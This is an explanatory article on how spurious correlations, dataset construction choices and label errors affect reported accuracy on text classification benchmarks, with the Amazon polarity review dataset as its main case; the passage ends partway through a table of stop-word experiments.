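# Spurious correlations in text classification benchmarks and what they do to reported accuracy: the Amazon polarity reviews as a case

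## How a classifier can score well for the wrong reason

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or the subject headings of a library. In sentiment analysis, the categories describe the writer's attitude toward something, in the simplest case as positive or negative. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which a developer collects labeled texts and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls labels assigned by humans "gold labels". Labels in large datasets often come from a cheaper source. In Amazon polarity, a benchmark of four million product reviews, they come from the buyers' star ratings.

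Classifiers are usually scored by accuracy, the share of texts for which the model's output matches the label. The error rate is the share for which it doesn't. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" scores 99.99%. When two classes are the same size, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and a score well above that means the model has found some regularity linking the texts to the labels.

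A large model can memorise its training texts, so developers measure accuracy on held-out data, labelled examples used only for testing. Normally they shuffle one collection and split it in two. The test assumes that the same process generated both parts and the same procedure sampled them, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and the random split ensures this. This assumption is usually called i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), and accuracy under it is called in-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right about further texts drawn in the same way, but it does not show which regularity the model found.

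### Genuine and spurious cues

A surface cue is a property of a text that one can identify without understanding it, such as a word, the text's length or its punctuation. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using four training sentences about films. Three are positive: "The performances were excellent", "strong and exquisite performances" and "The leads deliver stunning performances". The negative one is "The movie was horrible". The word "performances" appears in all three positive sentences but not in the negative one.

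Suppose a developer trains naive Bayes on these sentences. This classifier treats a text as a bag of words, using only its word counts. For each class, it multiplies the class's share of the training texts by the frequency, within that class, of every word in the new text. It adds one to each count so that an absent word does not make the product zero. The new text is the negative phrase "lackluster performances". "Lackluster" did not occur in training, and naive Bayes skips unknown words, so "performances" is the only word it uses. The positive sentences contain 13 words, three of them "performances"; the negative sentence contains four words, none of them "performances"; the vocabulary has 13 distinct words. The estimated frequencies are therefore (3+1)/(13+13) = 0.154 for the positive class and (0+1)/(4+13) = 0.059 for the negative. After multiplication by the class shares of 3/4 and 1/4,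 the positive score is nearly eight times the negative score, so the classifier labels the text positive. The larger number of positive sentences contributes a factor of three, but the word alone contributes a factor of 2.6, enough to produce the error even with equal class shares.

"Excellent" is a genuine cue because it expresses what the label measures, while "performances" is a spurious cue because it goes with the positive label in this dataset without expressing anything positive. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) distinguish the two by asking whether, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. In their classifier for film reviews, "spielberg" counted toward a positive prediction, and "seagal", after the actor Steven Seagal, counted more heavily toward a negative one than "failure"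 did.

Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader would not decide by that word alone. Eisenstein (2022) responds in *Informativeness and Invariance* with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both words then correlate with praise, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious cues requires knowledge of the task, not just counts of how often words appear with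 each label.

Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for judging an accuracy figure on reviews. Gardner and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that exploiting "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews and object to it only as a test of linguistic competence. Some words still don't fit neatly on either side of the distinction. "Not" expresses no sentiment, but inserting it can reverse a review's meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the label does depend on, are the more common kind in language tasks.

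### Why a random split cannot expose a shared cue

A larger version of the toy dataset has 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The word "performances" appears in 300 of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones. A developer randomly assigns 800 reviews to a training set and the other 200 to a held-out set. A very simple model labels a review positive if it contains the word and negative otherwise. The table gives the expected counts, along with those for 200 reviews from another website, where the word is equally common in positive and negative reviews.

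| Reviews | Training set | Held-out set | Another website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "performances" | 240 | 60 | 30 |
| Positive, without it | 160 | 40 | 70 |
| Negative, with "performances" | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Negative, without it | 400 | 100 | 70 |
| Accuracy of the one-word rule | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The held-out accuracy of 80% is correct for reviews from the same pool, but on the other website the rule does no better than chance. If a second model weighs the adjectives and also classifies 80% of the held-out reviews correctly, held-out accuracy can't show which model will still work on the other website. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified both the training images and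 similar test images by shape, location or the number of white pixels. It had learned location, which became clear only when the experimenters moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

Splitting the 1,000 reviews at random again would not expose the one-word rule, because that takes negative reviews containing "performances" and the pool has none. The rule makes 200 errors in the whole pool, all on positive reviews that lack the word. A random split puts about 40 of these in the held-out set, give or take five, so the accuracy stays within a few points of 80%. Cross-validation, which divides the pool into equal parts and tests on each in turn, gives this rule an average accuracy of exactly 80% because it tests every review once.

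More data from the same source does not remove a spurious correlation. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collection process in which a word starts out equally common in both classes. Whenever the collector draws a negative example containing the word, they discard it with probability *r* and draw another. The positive share among examples with the word then settles at 1/(2 − *r*), which is 50% with no bias, 67% when *r* is one half, and close to 100% as *r* approaches one. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset. A larger sample only reduces the random variation around it, so even a benchmark with millions of reviews can have this bias.

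*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes classifiers trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a collection of online discussion groups. The word "Posting", part of the message header, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier trained on the original posts scored 94.0% on held-out posts, while one trained after people had removed many such words scored 88.6%. On separately gathered web pages about the two subjects, the original classifier scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The gap of nearly 12 points between the two classifiers on the same pages is better evidence than the original classifier's fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, which also reflects every other difference between forum posts and web pages.

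### Correlation, use and inflation

Older names for the problem include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. In text, researchers had reported scattered cases by 2017, including models that picked the right ending of a short story without being given the story. The turning point was *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018). Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers had received a premise and written a hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone, although the task makes no sense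 without the premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where that baseline is about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers had left artefacts, which are regularities that come from how a dataset was made. Contradictions tended to contain words such as "nobody" and "never", entailments used generic words such as "animal", and neutral hypotheses were longer. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat the most common label in six of ten inference datasets, as *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) recounts. Several generations of models later, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) still describes ordinarily trained text models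 as often exploiting such shortcuts.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that many datasets contain artefacts, that supervised models exploit them, and that artefacts inflate performance. They called inflation a "corollary" of exploitation, but each claim needs its own evidence. We can establish that the word "performances" correlates with the positive label without any model, by counting and using a statistical test to rule out chance. The direct way to establish that a model uses the word is to change it, keep the sentiment, and see whether the output changes. To establish that this use inflates the score, we need to compare accuracy with and without the cue.

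Evidence that models use these artefacts came in 2018, when Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into an "Easy" set, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "Hard" set, which it got wrong. Three strong models scored 92% to 93% on the Easy part of SNLI and 69% to 73% on the Hard part. Reliance on artefacts would explain the drop, but so would difficulty, since examples that one model gets wrong tend to be harder. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the Hard set by construction, so a model that scores 70% there has learned a good deal that the classifier had not.

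Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models use the premise. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had got right and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they had trained further on the unedited data, gave the new correct answer for 76% to 90% of the SNLI pairs in five of the six possible label changes, but for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a model relies on the hypothesis alone. The larger study in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs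 with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that some models do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

Models trained on the same data can also differ in which patterns they use. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) took ten surface patterns that correlated with labels in MultiNLI, removed each one through small edits that kept the meaning, and measured the change in the model's output. BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the remaining pattern, even though the odds of its associated label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. On two sets of film reviews, *UNMASK* found no use of any of the 13 cues it could test. That result is weak evidence about spurious cues in reviews, because the cues were sentiment words, and a model that responds to sentiment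 has no reason to change its output when an edit leaves the sentiment alone. The result also comes from one model and one training run.

How much a spurious cue inflates accuracy depends on how many of the reviews containing it the model would already get right without it. Suppose that a model gets 90% of the toy reviews right without using "performances", at the same rate in every row of the table. It then already gets 54 of the 60 held-out reviews that contain the word right. If it also answers "positive" whenever the word occurs, it gets the other six right, and its accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. The cue scores 80% by itself but adds only three points. The gain can be zero if every review containing the spurious cue also contains a genuine one, such as "stunning".

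On real data, a model can rely on a cue enough to do badly on one group of texts, even though the cue adds very little to its overall accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxic comments, where mentions of certain identities correlate with the toxic label. Its accuracy was 92.6% overall but 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups, each defined by an identity and a label. Retraining the model's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 91.0%. Part of that loss may come from the smaller retraining sample rather than from relying less on the cue.

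### Held-out reshuffling

Since a random split preserves every regularity in the pool, a test for a spurious cue has to disturb one on purpose. Held-out reshuffling means rearranging the examples, words, fields or order of held-out data so that a suspected regularity stops helping, and then measuring the change. It has four forms:

- Scrambling the words of a text, or exchanging fields such as titles between reviews, measures how much of the score survives without word order or without the right pairing.
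- Re-dealing examples between the training and test sets by a criterion other than chance, such as the product under review, keeps a regularity on one side of the divide.
- Changing how often a cue goes with a label, for instance by adding negative reviews that contain "performances" to the toy's held-out set, makes the cue useless or misleading.
- Permuting the order of the test file cannot alter the accuracy of a classifier that takes each review separately, but a language model that gives the published order a clearly higher probability than shuffled ones has probably had that file in its pretraining text.

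## Tracing how the Amazon polarity data were made

One needs some idea of which regularities a dataset may contain before disturbing them. The dataset's construction is a good place to look, since each decision about what to collect, drop or count as positive can add or remove an artefact. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) introduced Amazon polarity as one of eight large datasets for testing convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. These networks need a lot of training data, and most open text collections of the time were small.

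The conference paper gives the dataset's size and fields but omits two filtering steps that appear in an earlier technical report, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015). Zhang and LeCun took a Stanford collection of Amazon reviews, kept those of moderate length, removed exact duplicates, left out the 3-star reviews and randomly sampled equal numbers of negative and positive reviews.

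### The source reviews

The source collection comes from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP), whose *Web data* page lists 34,686,770 reviews of 2,441,053 products by 6,643,669 users, written between June 1995 and March 2013. Books account for 12.9 million of the reviews, films and television for 7.9 million and music for 6.4 million, together more than three quarters of the total. Accuracy on Amazon polarity therefore probably reflects mostly how well a model classifies reviews of books, films and music.

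The same products and reviewers appear repeatedly. The average product has 14 reviews. There are 56,772 users with more than 50 reviews each, so less than 1% of the users wrote at least 8% of the reviews. A bad product's name will tend to go with the negative label, and a generous, prolific reviewer's favorite phrases will tend to go with the positive one. Both would be spurious cues that remain in both the training and test sets after a random split.

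SNAP also warns of duplicates. Amazon merges the reviews of some products, so the same review can appear in the collection under more than one product.

### The length filter

Zhang and LeCun kept only reviews of between 100 and 1,014 characters. Their network ignores everything after the 1,014th character, so every review in the dataset fits into it whole. The network's input limit thus became the benchmark's maximum review length, even for testing models without that limit.

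The filter greatly reduced the variation in review length. Reviews in the source run from 3 to 32,788 characters, with a mean of about 764. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) reports a mean of 432 characters, or 91 words, for Amazon polarity. If unhappy buyers tend to write longer or shorter reviews than happy ones, then length is a surface cue. Cutting off both ends of the range limits this cue, but length can still be a cue among the remaining reviews.

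The filter could raise or lower accuracy. It drops reviews such as "Great product!", which are easy to classify, but it also drops long reviews that praise a film's first half and condemn the second, which are probably harder. Accuracy on Amazon polarity doesn't directly measure how well a model classifies either kind.

### Exact duplicates

Zhang and LeCun found many reviews with the same title and text, and removed the repeats. According to the GitHub page for their code, *Crepe*, the datasets in the original technical report had duplication issues that they later fixed. Repeats matter because a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data, so a model can label the test copy correctly from memory.

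The results before and after the correction suggest how much this can matter. Zhang and LeCun originally reported 96.34% accuracy on Amazon polarity for the larger of the two networks, and 94.49% in the corrected version. On a companion dataset with all five star ratings as classes, the same network fell from 73.28% to 58.69%. A bag-of-words classifier with a 5,000-word vocabulary rose on both datasets, from 85.54% to 89.86% on the first and from 51.93% to 54.17% on the second. This is what one would expect if the network had memorised repeated reviews, since the bag-of-words classifier has so few adjustable numbers that it can memorise little. However, Zhang and LeCun changed the sizes of several datasets in the same revision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated reviews.

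The correction catches only exact matches. Two copies that differ by one comma both stay in.

### Dropping 3 stars and balancing the classes

Zhang and LeCun counted 1 and 2 stars as negative and 4 and 5 stars as positive. Their source counts add up to the full 34,686,770 reviews, so the counts include reviews that the length filter and duplicate removal would exclude. The shares in the table are the combined result of every step.

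| Stars | Label | Reviews in the source | Reviews in Amazon polarity | Share of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 2,746,559 | 1,275,000 | 46% |
| 2 | Negative | 1,791,219 | 725,000 | 40% |
| 3 | None | 2,892,566 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Positive | 6,551,166 | 725,000 | 11% |
| 5 | Positive | 20,705,260 | 1,275,000 | 6% |

The dataset's creators left out 3-star reviews because some are not obviously negative or positive. They cite earlier studies in which people judging the polarity of random texts agreed only about 60% to 80% of the time. A third, neutral class was possible but would have meant fewer examples per class.

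Leaving out 3-star reviews makes the labels cleaner and the task easier. About 8% of the source reviews have 3 stars, but someone classifying new texts without star ratings cannot remove such middling cases first. The classifier will have to call each one positive or negative, and the benchmark does not show how it will do so. The omission probably also strengthens the link between sentiment words and labels, since one would expect lukewarm reviews to contain both "good" and "disappointing".

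Balancing the classes is a larger change. Excluding 3-star reviews, the source has 4.54 million negative reviews and 27.26 million positive ones, so about 14% are negative, compared with 50% in Amazon polarity. A program that labels everything positive would therefore score 86% on those source reviews and 50% on the benchmark. A model's precision on negative reviews, the share of its "negative" outputs that are right, would also be lower on the source mix than on the benchmark.

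Balancing also makes weak cues more useful. Suppose a word is twice as likely to appear in a negative review as in a positive one. The source has six times as many positive reviews as negative ones, so 75% of the reviews containing the word are still positive, and a model with no other evidence should answer "positive" whether or not the word appears. In the balanced data, only a third of the reviews containing the word are positive, so the model should answer "negative" when the word appears. For a word to change the answer in the source, it would have to be more than six times as likely to appear in a negative review as in a positive one.

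The same arithmetic applies to types of product. If 30% of the reviews of some type of software were negative in the source, roughly 72% would be negative in Amazon polarity, because negative reviews were about six times as likely to be selected. This assumes that the length filter affects both classes alike. A word like "install" would then help predict the negative label even though it expresses no opinion. The difference between products already existed in the source, where it would rarely change a prediction, but balancing made it large enough to do so.

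Zhang and LeCun gave 4-star reviews more weight in the benchmark, where they make up 36% of positive reviews, compared with 24% in the source. If 4-star reviews mention faults more often than 5-star reviews, as seems likely, the positive class is somewhat harder to classify than a natural sample. The negative class is close to its natural mix, with 1-star reviews making up 64% of it, compared with 61% in the source.

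The last step was a random split, with 1,800,000 training reviews and 200,000 test reviews in each class. It ignored product, author and date.

### What the label records

The label in Amazon polarity is the reviewer's star rating, reduced to two values. Nobody else read the review to judge whether its text is positive. The rating and the text usually agree, but they can disagree in several ways, as the following shortened and invented reviews show.

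| Kind of mismatch | Review | Stars | What a reader of the text would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about delivery | "A wonderful novel, but it came three weeks late with a torn cover." | 1 | Positive about the book, negative about the purchase |
| Sarcasm | "This printer makes an excellent doorstop." | 1 | Negative, if the reader gets the joke |
| Stars the wrong way round | "The best blender I have ever owned." | 1 | Positive |
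| No opinion in the text | "This is the 1998 edition, with the index at the back." | 4 | Impossible to tell |

Only the blender review is a plain labeling error. The sarcastic review has the right label, so a classifier that gets it wrong by taking "excellent" at face value should be marked wrong. Treating sarcasm as label noise would discount such errors.

Delivery complaints are harder to classify as genuine or spurious cues because the answer depends on what the label is supposed to measure. "Late" and "torn" are genuine cues if it measures satisfaction with the purchase, but spurious if it measures the writer's opinion of the product. In the second case, a model that uses them will do worse on reviews of the same novel from a site that doesn't sell anything. The term "sentiment analysis" could refer to either measure. Anyone reporting a figure on Amazon polarity can avoid this ambiguity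 by describing the task as predicting whether a buyer gave a high or a low rating.

These mismatches also affect the score differently. The text gives no sign that a writer confused the ends of the scale, so these errors lower every model's score by about the same amount. If a model classifies 97% of texts correctly and 3% of the labels are wrong at random, it matches the label in 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 94.2% of cases. The second term covers texts where both the model and the label are wrong. Mismatches caused by delivery complaints, however, can be predicted from the text. A model that learns to answer "negative" at any mention of a late parcel will match more labels than one that classifies the reviewer's opinion of the book, so mismatches that follow a pattern can raise the reported accuracy of a model that learns it.

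### How many labels are wrong

The best-known estimates of label errors in reviews come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examines ten datasets. These include a collection of 9,996,437 Amazon reviews, which is not Amazon polarity, and the test set of 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, the Internet Movie Database.

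Northcutt and colleagues could not read all ten million reviews, so they first used a model to find reviews whose labels might be wrong. For both sets of reviews they used fastText, a simple and fast text classifier. They trained it by cross-validation, so the prediction for each review came from a model that had not trained on that review's label. They then used a method called confident learning to estimate from these predictions how many labels were wrong. They flagged that number of reviews, starting with those where the model's probability for the recorded label was furthest below its probability for another label.

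Northcutt and colleagues then checked all the flagged film reviews and a random sample of 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews. Five crowd workers looked at each review and could choose the recorded label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. A recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

| | Amazon reviews (not Amazon polarity) | IMDB test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 9,996,437 | 25,000 |
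| Flagged by the model | 533,249 | 1,310 |
| Checked by workers | 1,000 | 1,310 |
| Counted as errors | 732 | 725 |
| Errors where a majority chose the model's label | 302 | 173 |
| Errors where no option had a majority | 430 | 552 |
| Estimated error rate | 3.90% | 2.90% |

The headline error rates include ambiguous reviews as well as mislabeled ones. In more than half of the Amazon errors and three quarters of the IMDB errors, the workers did not agree on any answer. Counting only the cases where a majority preferred the other label, the error rate is about 1.6% for the Amazon reviews and 0.7% for IMDB.

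If the Amazon rates also held for Amazon polarity, a perfect reader would match between 96.1% and 98.4% of the labels, depending on how many of the ambiguous reviews' labels they matched. Zhang and colleagues reported a lowest error rate of 4.93% on the dataset, so wrong and ambiguous labels could account for a third to four fifths of that error. This estimate is rough because the two sets come from different selections of reviews, and leaving out 3-star reviews should have removed some of the ambiguity.

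The true rate may also be higher, because the workers saw only flagged examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to check unflagged images as well. The experts judged about 16% of these to be mislabeled, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. The reviews had no such check. A model flags a review's label when the text suggests a different one, so it may also miss a wrong label that agrees with a spurious cue.

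The ImageNet results also bear on whether models learn the pattern in label errors. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on only the images for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. But the larger network reproduced more of the wrong labels on images it had not trained on, which requires the errors to follow some pattern. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open, and they did not repeat the comparison on reviews.

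### The fields that survive

Each example in the released dataset has three fields: the label, the title and the content, which is the body of the review. The *Dataset Card for Amazon Review Polarity* documents these fields on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many public datasets. The card's sample review is titled "Great CD" and labeled positive, which shows how much a title can reveal about the label.

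Two accuracy figures reported for Amazon polarity may come from models given different inputs. Zhang and colleagues used both the title and the content of each review, whereas the card's settings for automatic evaluation pass only the content to the model. The card also lists the annotations as crowdsourced, which a reader could take to mean that independent workers judged the texts. Its sections on the annotation process, biases and other known limitations contain only a placeholder asking for more information.

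SNAP's records are much richer. Each has a product number, the product's title and price, the user's number and profile name, the votes on whether the review was helpful, the exact score and the time of posting. The released benchmark has none of these, and their absence rules out several simple checks:

- Without product numbers, nobody can keep all the reviews of one product on the same side of a split, or see whether accuracy is lower on products that are absent from the training data.
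- User numbers would do the same for writers with recognisable habits.
- Dates would make it possible to train on earlier reviews and test on later ones, which is closer to how people use a classifier.
- The exact score would show how many of a model's errors fall on 2-star and 4-star reviews, where the text is more likely to be mixed.

Someone with both files could recover much of this by matching titles and texts against the source. Some reviews would match several products because of the merging on Amazon's site, and small formatting differences could prevent an exact match.

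### The sister datasets

Zhang and colleagues built each of their other datasets in a similar way, by taking a large existing collection, using labels that came with it or could be derived from it, and drawing the same number of examples for each class. Three of these datasets often appear beside Amazon polarity in tables of results. The average lengths below come from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*.

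| Dataset | Text | Origin of the label | Training and test examples | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon polarity | Title and body of product reviews | Writer's stars | 3,600,000 and 400,000 | 91 words |
| Yelp polarity | Reviews of businesses | Writer's stars | 560,000 and 38,000 | 153 words |
| AG News | Title and description of news articles | Category in the source collection | 120,000 and 7,600 | 45 words |
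| DBpedia | Title and abstract of Wikipedia articles | Class in the DBpedia database | 560,000 and 70,000 | 55 words |

Yelp polarity is the most similar dataset to Amazon polarity. The conference paper describes its negative class as 1 and 2 stars and its positive class as "3 and 4". Taken literally, that would leave out every 5-star review and put the ambiguous 3-star reviews in the positive class, contrary to the reasoning for Amazon. "3 and 4" may be a mistake for "4 and 5". If it isn't, scores on the two datasets are harder to compare, because including 3-star reviews in the positive class would make Yelp polarity the harder task for a reason unrelated to what is being reviewed.

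For AG News, Zhang and colleagues chose the four largest categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) from a collection of 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 sources. An article about a computer company's profits could belong to business or to science and technology, and its label is whichever category it had in the collection. As with star ratings, a model can score higher by learning the habits of whoever assigned the category.

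Zhang and colleagues chose DBpedia's 14 classes, such as company, village and album, so that they would not overlap. The database's editors defined its classes largely from infoboxes, the summary panels on Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia articles usually open by stating what kind of thing their subject is, so an abstract about a village is likely to contain the word "village". That word is a surface cue, but it is also real evidence of the class, so a high score from word counts alone on DBpedia would not indicate an artefact.

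## Measuring how far reduced or scrambled text goes

A simple way to check a benchmark is to remove information from the text, such as the word order, most of the vocabulary or a whole field like the title, and measure a classifier's accuracy on what remains. If the classifier still scores well, a high score on the full text is no evidence that a model needed the missing information.

### From word counts to a prediction

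A bag of words for the invented review "Not a great phone, not a great price" ignores punctuation and capital letters and records only that "not", "a" and "great" occur twice and "phone" and "price" once. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. A bag of *n*-grams counts runs such as "not a" and "not a great" as well as single words, so it keeps a little of the word order.

Logistic regression turns the counts into a prediction. It multiplies each word's count by that word's weight and adds the results to a constant to get a score *s*. The probability of the positive label is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is 50% when the score is zero and approaches 100% as the score rises. The weights below are invented, and the constant is zero.

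| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| not | 2 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| a | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| phone | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| price | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Score | | | +1.6 |

A score of 1.6 gives an 83% probability that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it wrongly. If the classifier also has a weight of −2.0 for the n-gram "not a great", which occurs twice, the score falls to −2.4 and the probability to 8%.

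In the simplest version of training, the algorithm goes through the labeled reviews one at a time and changes each word's weight by a small step, multiplied by the word's count and by the error, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. With a step of 0.1, this review's negative label lowers the weight of "great" from 1.6 to 1.43 and that of "phone" from −0.10 to −0.18. "Phone" expresses no opinion, but the algorithm applies the same rule to every word. If phones get as much praise as criticism in the training data, other reviews will raise the weight again. If they get more criticism, "phone" can keep a negative weight and become a spurious cue.

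### What word counts achieved in 2015

When Zhang and colleagues released Amazon polarity, they tested logistic regression on counts of the 50,000 most frequent words in the training set (a bag of words) and on counts of the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words. They compared these models with several networks that process text in order, including a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one word to the next.

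The table gives error rates in percent on all eight of their datasets. Two of these are new here. Yahoo Answers contains questions and their answers, sorted by topic, and Sogou News contains Chinese news articles written in Roman letters. The last column gives the bag of words' gain over guessing, divided by the best model's gain over guessing on that dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Bag of words | N-grams | LSTM | Lowest error of any model | Share of best gain |
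|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon polarity | 2 | 9.60 | 7.98 | 6.10 | 4.93 | 90% |
| Amazon, five star ratings | 5 | 45.36 | 45.73 | 40.57 | 40.43 | 88% |
| Yelp polarity | 2 | 7.76 | 4.36 | 5.26 | 4.36 | 93% |
| Yelp, five star ratings | 5 | 42.01 | 43.74 | 41.83 | 37.95 | 90% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.11 | 31.53 | 29.16 | 28.80 | 96% |
| AG News | 4 | 11.19 | 7.96 | 13.94 | 7.64 | 95% |
| Sogou News | 5 | 7.15 | 2.92 | 4.82 | 2.81 | 94% |
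| DBpedia | 14 | 3.39 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 98% |

On Amazon polarity, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The bag-of-words model scored 90.4%, 40.4 points above chance, and the best character network scored 95.1%, 45.1 points above chance. Word counts alone thus achieve about 90% of the network's gain. Later models have scored higher, which lowers this share, but it can't fall below about 81% because no model can gain more than 50 points.

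The bag of words got 38,400 of the 400,000 test reviews wrong and the character network 19,720, so the network removed nearly half of the errors. That reduction matters when comparing the two models. The gain over chance is more relevant to whether a score of 90% shows any grasp of sentences, because a model with no access to sentences can reach that score.

Amazon polarity isn't unusually easy for word counts, which supply 94% to 98% of the best gain on the datasets labeled by topic and less on the four sets of reviews. This makes sense, since an article about football will contain football words in any order, while a review can praise one thing and condemn another. Dataset size also matters, because Zhang and colleagues found that their character networks began to beat the n-gram models only on datasets with several million texts. On AG News, which has 120,000 training articles, the basic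 character networks did worse than the bag of words, so the lowest error there may understate how much word order could add.

The difference in accuracy between the bag-of-words and n-gram models is an imperfect measure of what short phrases contribute. On Amazon polarity, the n-gram model scored 1.6 points higher, a difference of about 6,500 test reviews. But it has ten times as many weights to fit, and it did slightly worse than the bag-of-words model on Yahoo Answers and both five-star datasets.

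In Zhang and LeCun's corrected report, a bag of words with a 5,000-word vocabulary scored only half a point less than one with 50,000 words. Most author and product names are too rare to appear in the smaller vocabulary, so memorised names probably contribute little to the bag-of-words score. Common product words such as "book" or "software" would still be included.

The 90% score shows that the task needs little syntax, but none of these results show that the score comes from spurious cues. A bag-of-words model uses "excellent" and "waste" in the same way as it uses a director's name, and reviews full of genuine cues would produce the same high score. Distinguishing genuine cues from spurious ones requires looking at the individual words.

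### Removing the sentiment words

Deleting the words that obviously express an opinion helps isolate spurious cues. *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2022) went further. It deleted everything except stop words, very common words with mainly grammatical functions, such as "and", "of" and "the", and then shuffled what was left. A review such as "The food was cold and the waiter ignored us" would become something like "and was the the".

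They trained BERT on these remnants and compared it with BERT trained on the full texts. They also tried a much simpler method, essentially naive Bayes applied to the frequencies of the stop words. All the datasets have two balanced classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Dataset | Content | BERT, full text | Stop-word frequencies | BERT, stop words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 97.6% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
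| IMDB | Film reviews | 94.2% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 66.9% | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film reviews | 85.2% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| SST | Film reviews | 92.4% | 62.4% | 60.3% |
| Twitter | Posts expressing an emotion | 98.4% | 58.2% | 57.8% |

Yelp, the closest of these to Amazon polarity, has the highest stop-word score. It is 27 points above chance, more than half of BERT's gain over chance on the full reviews. Length may explain part of this, since a long review gives the classifier more stop words to use as evidence than a short post does.

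Liusie and colleagues treat any predictive value in the shuffled stop words as spurious, which is too strong. The standard list they used contains "not", "no", "but" and "very". A review with many uses of "not" is more likely to be a complaint, because the word helps express the writer's opinion. Rerunning the test without the negations would show how much of the 77% depends on them.

The stop-word scores show what information the data contain, but not whether a model trained on ordinary reviews uses it. Liusie and colleagues therefore also trained models on full IMDB reviews and gave them only stop words at test time. They tested BERT and a network of the same design without pretraining, on IMDB and two other sources.

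| Model trained on full IMDB reviews | Test input | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full text | 94.2% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| BERT | Stop words only | 57.7% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
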